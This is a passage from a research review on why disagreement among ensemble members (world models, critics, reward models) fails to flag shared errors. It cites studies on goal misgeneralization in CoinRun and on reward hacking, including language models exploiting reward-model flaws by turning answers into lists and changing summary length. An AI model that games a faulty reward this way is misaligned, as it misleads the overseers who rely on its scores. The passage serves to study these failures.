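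Khan and Šiljak therefore tested whether the predictors used this information. They kept the current frame and replaced the two earlier ones with copies of it, which removed all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, where the block had typically moved 46 pixels over the three frames, the replacement changed the members' prediction error by less than 3%. When the two earlier frames came from a different rollout instead, error rose by 6% to 65%, depending on the model and floor. The predictions depended on the earlier frames, but hardly at all on how the block had moved between them.

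Training gave the ensemble members little reason to use earlier frames. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine what happens next. The training data also contained only one level of friction.

Suppose every member of the ensemble has learned to predict that the block moves by the amount of the push, regardless of how it was already moving. If the block slides 10 pixels after the push ends, every member predicts no movement. All the predictions are wrong by 10 pixels, but the disagreement between them is zero.

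This could also explain why disagreement fell instead of staying level. On the normal floor, a moving block is in contact with the pusher, and the members may disagree about the effect of the push. On the slippery floor, the block often moves without contact, and the members may then all predict no movement. Khan and Šiljak did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that disagreement fell even among steps in which the block had moved the same distance.

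The study is limited to one task and one type of model, in a simulator without randomness. The ensemble had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published version of the model. Better training would change the level of disagreement and perhaps the alarm rates. But the test of motion gave the same result on the published model, so undertraining doesn't explain why the predictors didn't use motion. The probe's error was also large, typically 4.8 pixels against a prediction error of 7.9, but correcting for it made the effect of the slippery floor larger.

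### Errors that build up in imagined rollouts

On familiar data, disagreement was a useful guide to physical error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, or 0.41 after Khan and Šiljak allowed for how far the block had moved. A planner looks further ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model, and by the fifteenth imagined step the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

A test that pooled all the steps would have hidden this decline. Disagreement and error both grow as a rollout gets longer, so they correlate across steps even if disagreement can't identify which rollouts have gone wrong. In Khan and Šiljak's data, the step count alone ranked errors as well as disagreement did.

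Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different failure in the type of model that Dreamer uses, which learns a compact internal state from images. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks and measured disagreement among five networks that predict the next internal state. The model predicted 50 steps ahead from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. The team then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

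Disagreement was high at the start of the unfamiliar rollouts but soon dropped to the level of the familiar ones, while the error in body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined rollouts drifting back towards states that were common in training. For example, a simulated runner might stumble and fall while its model predicts that it recovers its stride. The members' predictions of the next stride then agree because the training data contained many like it. By contrast, a model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high.

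The agent also tended to do well in the familiar states, so the model overestimated rewards. The model's reward predictions were accurate when it received real observations at each step.

The evidence for the drift is weaker than that for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement there was high, so some of the later fall in disagreement may be regression to the mean.

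Khan and Šiljak did not reproduce the drift. In their model, disagreement rose roughly steadily over 50 imagined steps but stopped ranking the errors well. The results may differ because their model predicts the features of a fixed encoder instead of an internal state learned along with the dynamics. In both studies, disagreement reflected how well the members had learned the imagined situation, which could be far from the real one.

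### How much of this applies to critics

The argument about concept shift applies directly to critics. If a floor becomes slippery but the critics' inputs don't show it, the spread of their value estimates can't reflect the change, even if the true return has fallen sharply.

The predictors ignored motion because it added almost nothing to their predictions in training, but critics may not ignore it. A critic learns from rewards, so it may discard even more of its input, but training would favor tracking motion in a task where sliding objects reduce its reward. Critics with independent targets can also disagree because of epistemic uncertainty about later states, which a one-step predictor doesn't capture.

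The overestimated rewards are a concern for agents like Dreamer, whose critics learn from imagined rollouts. If several critics trained on the same overoptimistic rollouts, they could all learn the same inflated values. Neither study tested this by training critics.

### A coin missing from the agent's internal state

A network can also discard a feature that seemed irrelevant in training but turns out to define the task. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues studied this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. This failure, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in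 training, is called goal misgeneralization.

The agent was a single policy, not an ensemble, and it could hand over control to an expert that had trained with the coin in different places. In one group of tests, it did so when its choice of action was uncertain, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. This worked better than never handing over control, but most handovers came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin.

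Asking the expert for help at random moments worked significantly better, with the same total amount of help. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier, before the agent had made its mistake. An anomaly detector that monitored the policy's internal features did only about as well as asking at random.

To find out why, the team trained two more policies, directly on the test levels, to decide when to ask. One, given the game image, asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, given only the original agent's internal features, asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, because they trained these policies to earn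 reward rather than to detect coins, but it fits the agent's behaviour.

The members of an ensemble trained in the same way would probably all fail to represent the coin, though Trinh and colleagues tested no ensembles. In training, running right always led to the coin, so each member could estimate value without representing it. Five critics could all give a high value to a state just past the coin, although the agent will run on to the wall and earn nothing. Some members might keep information about the coin by chance, and their estimates might then differ, but nothing in the training makes this likely.

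Moving the coin causes a covariate shift, because the image then contains something new. An unfamiliar input therefore doesn't guarantee disagreement either. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, where critics' disagreement helped to predict catastrophes, the hazards had affected the agents' rewards during training.

### Critics that agree on the wrong reward

Critics trained on a faulty reward can all predict that reward accurately and still assign high values to behaviour the designer didn't want. If a cleaning robot earns reward for a room that looks clean, hiding rubbish under the carpet has a high value. With more experience, the critics' estimates of this value converge, so disagreement falls as the robot learns to exploit the faulty reward, a behaviour known as reward hacking.

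An ensemble might help if its members learned different rewards. Researchers have tested this on language models. A reward model learns from human preferences between pairs of responses, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model scores a finished response, while a critic estimates future reward. Critics learn from the reward model's scores, so its errors affect them too.

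In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested these ensembles by pretraining five language models of the same size from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuning each into five reward models with different seeds. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks. On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more about responses chosen to score highly, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. In two of the tasks, pairs of reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

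In one summarisation test, the outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's in 85.3% of comparisons, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. Varying pretraining therefore removed some errors that remained when only the fine-tuning seed varied.

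The members still shared several errors. When the language model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. All the ensemble's members rewarded these changes, so subtracting the spread of their scores would have done little to prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues inferred that the high scores were spurious because the outputs had moved so far from the human data, but they did not ask people to rate the outputs.

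### Why a larger ensemble keeps the shared error

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, explains this result mathematically. Suppose each reward model comes from an independent run of the same training procedure. As the number of models, n, grows, their average score approaches r̄, the score the procedure gives on average. A language model trained optimally on the ensemble then performs like one trained on r̄, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble solves the problem. If the procedure has a systematic bias, averaging removes the random errors but not the bias.

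Training can greatly amplify the remaining error. The optimal language model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If every reward model overrates a response by 1, its probability relative to that of a correctly scored response rises by a factor of exp(1/λ). The factor is about 7.4 for λ = 0.5 and 55 for λ = 0.25, however many reward models there are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments on ensembles.

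*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Write the score from member i as the true quality q plus an error eᵢ. For any h,

q + eᵢ = (q + h) + (eᵢ − h)

If five reward models all score a response 8, its quality could be 8, or it could be 3 with every model overestimating it by 5. The disagreement is zero in both cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

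The paper also estimates how much independent evidence an ensemble contains. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. In the paper's tests, four language-model judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8.

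The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic. The tests measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, five judges together chose slightly better answers than single judges. Penalising their disagreement made no detectable difference compared with using their plain average.

### What critic disagreement adds to reward discounting

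Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports much better results from combining disagreement among critics with disagreement among people who judge the rewards. The method scores an action by

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the mean of the critics' estimates, σ_m is the spread of those estimates, and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' reward judgments. With the settings used, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h.

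The main experiment used a small grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 10 and visiting a "trap" gave a reward of 4 but harmed the true objective. The table shows the average number of trap visits near the end of training.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Critic disagreement measured but not used | 14.8 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured but not used | 13.5 |
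| Discounting by critic disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

Discounting by critic disagreement alone removed about three quarters of the trap visits. The critics may have disagreed only because the trap was unfamiliar early in training, so this result doesn't show that they detected a faulty reward. An agent that avoids a state also has little chance to become familiar with it. Apart from the goal, the grid had no unfamiliar state with a good reward that the method should have learned to visit.

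Critic disagreement also faded as the agent gained experience, while annotator disagreement at the trap remained high. Suppose the critics value the trap action at 10 and another action at 8. When their spread is 1 for the trap action and 0.2 for the other, the trap scores 5 and the other action 6.67, so the agent avoids the trap. Once both spreads have fallen to 0.1, the trap scores 9.09 and the other action 7.27, so the agent takes the trap. If the annotators still differ by 1 about the trap and agree about the other action, including their disagreement lowers the trap's score to 4.76, and the agent avoids it.

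However, the annotators were simulated. One of them had noise with a standard deviation of 1 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators disagreed more at the traps by design. If real people all misjudged a trap in the same way, the annotator disagreement term would also be zero.

The study's average true return was −4.0, the score of an agent that uses all 40 of its steps without reaching the goal. The average observed return was 9.1, which suggests that the agent did reach the goal, and Singha doesn't reconcile the two figures. The formula also rewards uncertainty instead of penalizing it when values are negative. An action with a mean of −10 scores −10 if all members agree and −5 if the total spread is 1.

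### Making the members differ

Separate pretraining is the best-supported way to make ensemble members differ, based on the reward-model experiments. It takes a lot of compute, and the models still shared errors that came from the preference data or from patterns that were easy for all the models to learn.

Khan and Šiljak did not test different encoders or randomized prior functions. They argue that more diversity would not have repaired their ensemble, because members that ignore the block's motion cannot disagree about its effect. This argument is convincing for different random seeds, but less so for prior functions. Suppose a member predicts that the block will move by ap + bm, where p is the push and m is the block's previous motion. If p and m are always equal in training, the data fix only a + b = 1. If the block then slides without a push and m = 10, the prediction is 10b. The members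 agree if they all have b near zero, as the test of motion suggests they did. Prior functions that depend on motion would give the members different values of b, so their predictions for the sliding block would differ.

Even a very diverse ensemble, however, can't respond to a slippery floor before the block's motion reveals it.

### Varied training worlds

Training in more varied worlds makes the members more likely to use features they would otherwise ignore. Khan and Šiljak think training on floors with different friction would very likely fix the failure they found. But the next robot may encounter a change in something else that was constant in training, such as a heavier object or a worn gripper. Khan and Šiljak also point to methods that estimate properties such as friction and payload from the robot's recent movements, but they have not yet tested whether these would make disagreement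 useful again.

In CoinRun, moving the coin during training separates the reward from the right-hand wall, and the expert that helped the agent was trained this way. To add this variation, the designer has to know which features of the training worlds happen to coincide. Variation also can't correct a reward function that rewards the wrong thing in every world.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

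A robot can also check its predictions against what it then observes. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the prediction error roughly doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, prediction error flagged 85% of the 80-pixel shoves and disagreement flagged 6%. This check works even when all the members make the same mistake, because it compares their predictions with observations instead of with each other.

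The observed error can warn of a problem only after the robot has acted, which is too late if the first mistake is fatal. Noise would also raise the observed error, but the simulator had none. The check is also limited to what the model predicts. When Khan and Šiljak made the robot's arm sluggish, neither the observed error nor disagreement rose, though physical error didn't rise either.

A critic's TD error can stay small for a long time even when its value estimates are wrong, because the target includes the critic's own estimate. After a CoinRun agent has passed the coin, each step to the right gives no reward, just as in training. A critic whose estimates don't depend on the coin would therefore have a small TD error until the agent reached the wall.

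A faulty reward passes this check too, since the agent receives the reward its critics predicted. Finding the fault requires a separate measure of quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes using two such measures with unrelated errors, so that their noise cancels out in the estimate of the error that the ensemble members share. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, 80 pairs of responses were far too few for a useful bound on the ensemble's error, and the paper estimates that it would take about 100,000. Open-ended questions are harder still. Two learned judges from different model families had a rank correlation of −0.21 on them, so they tended to rank the responses in opposite orders.
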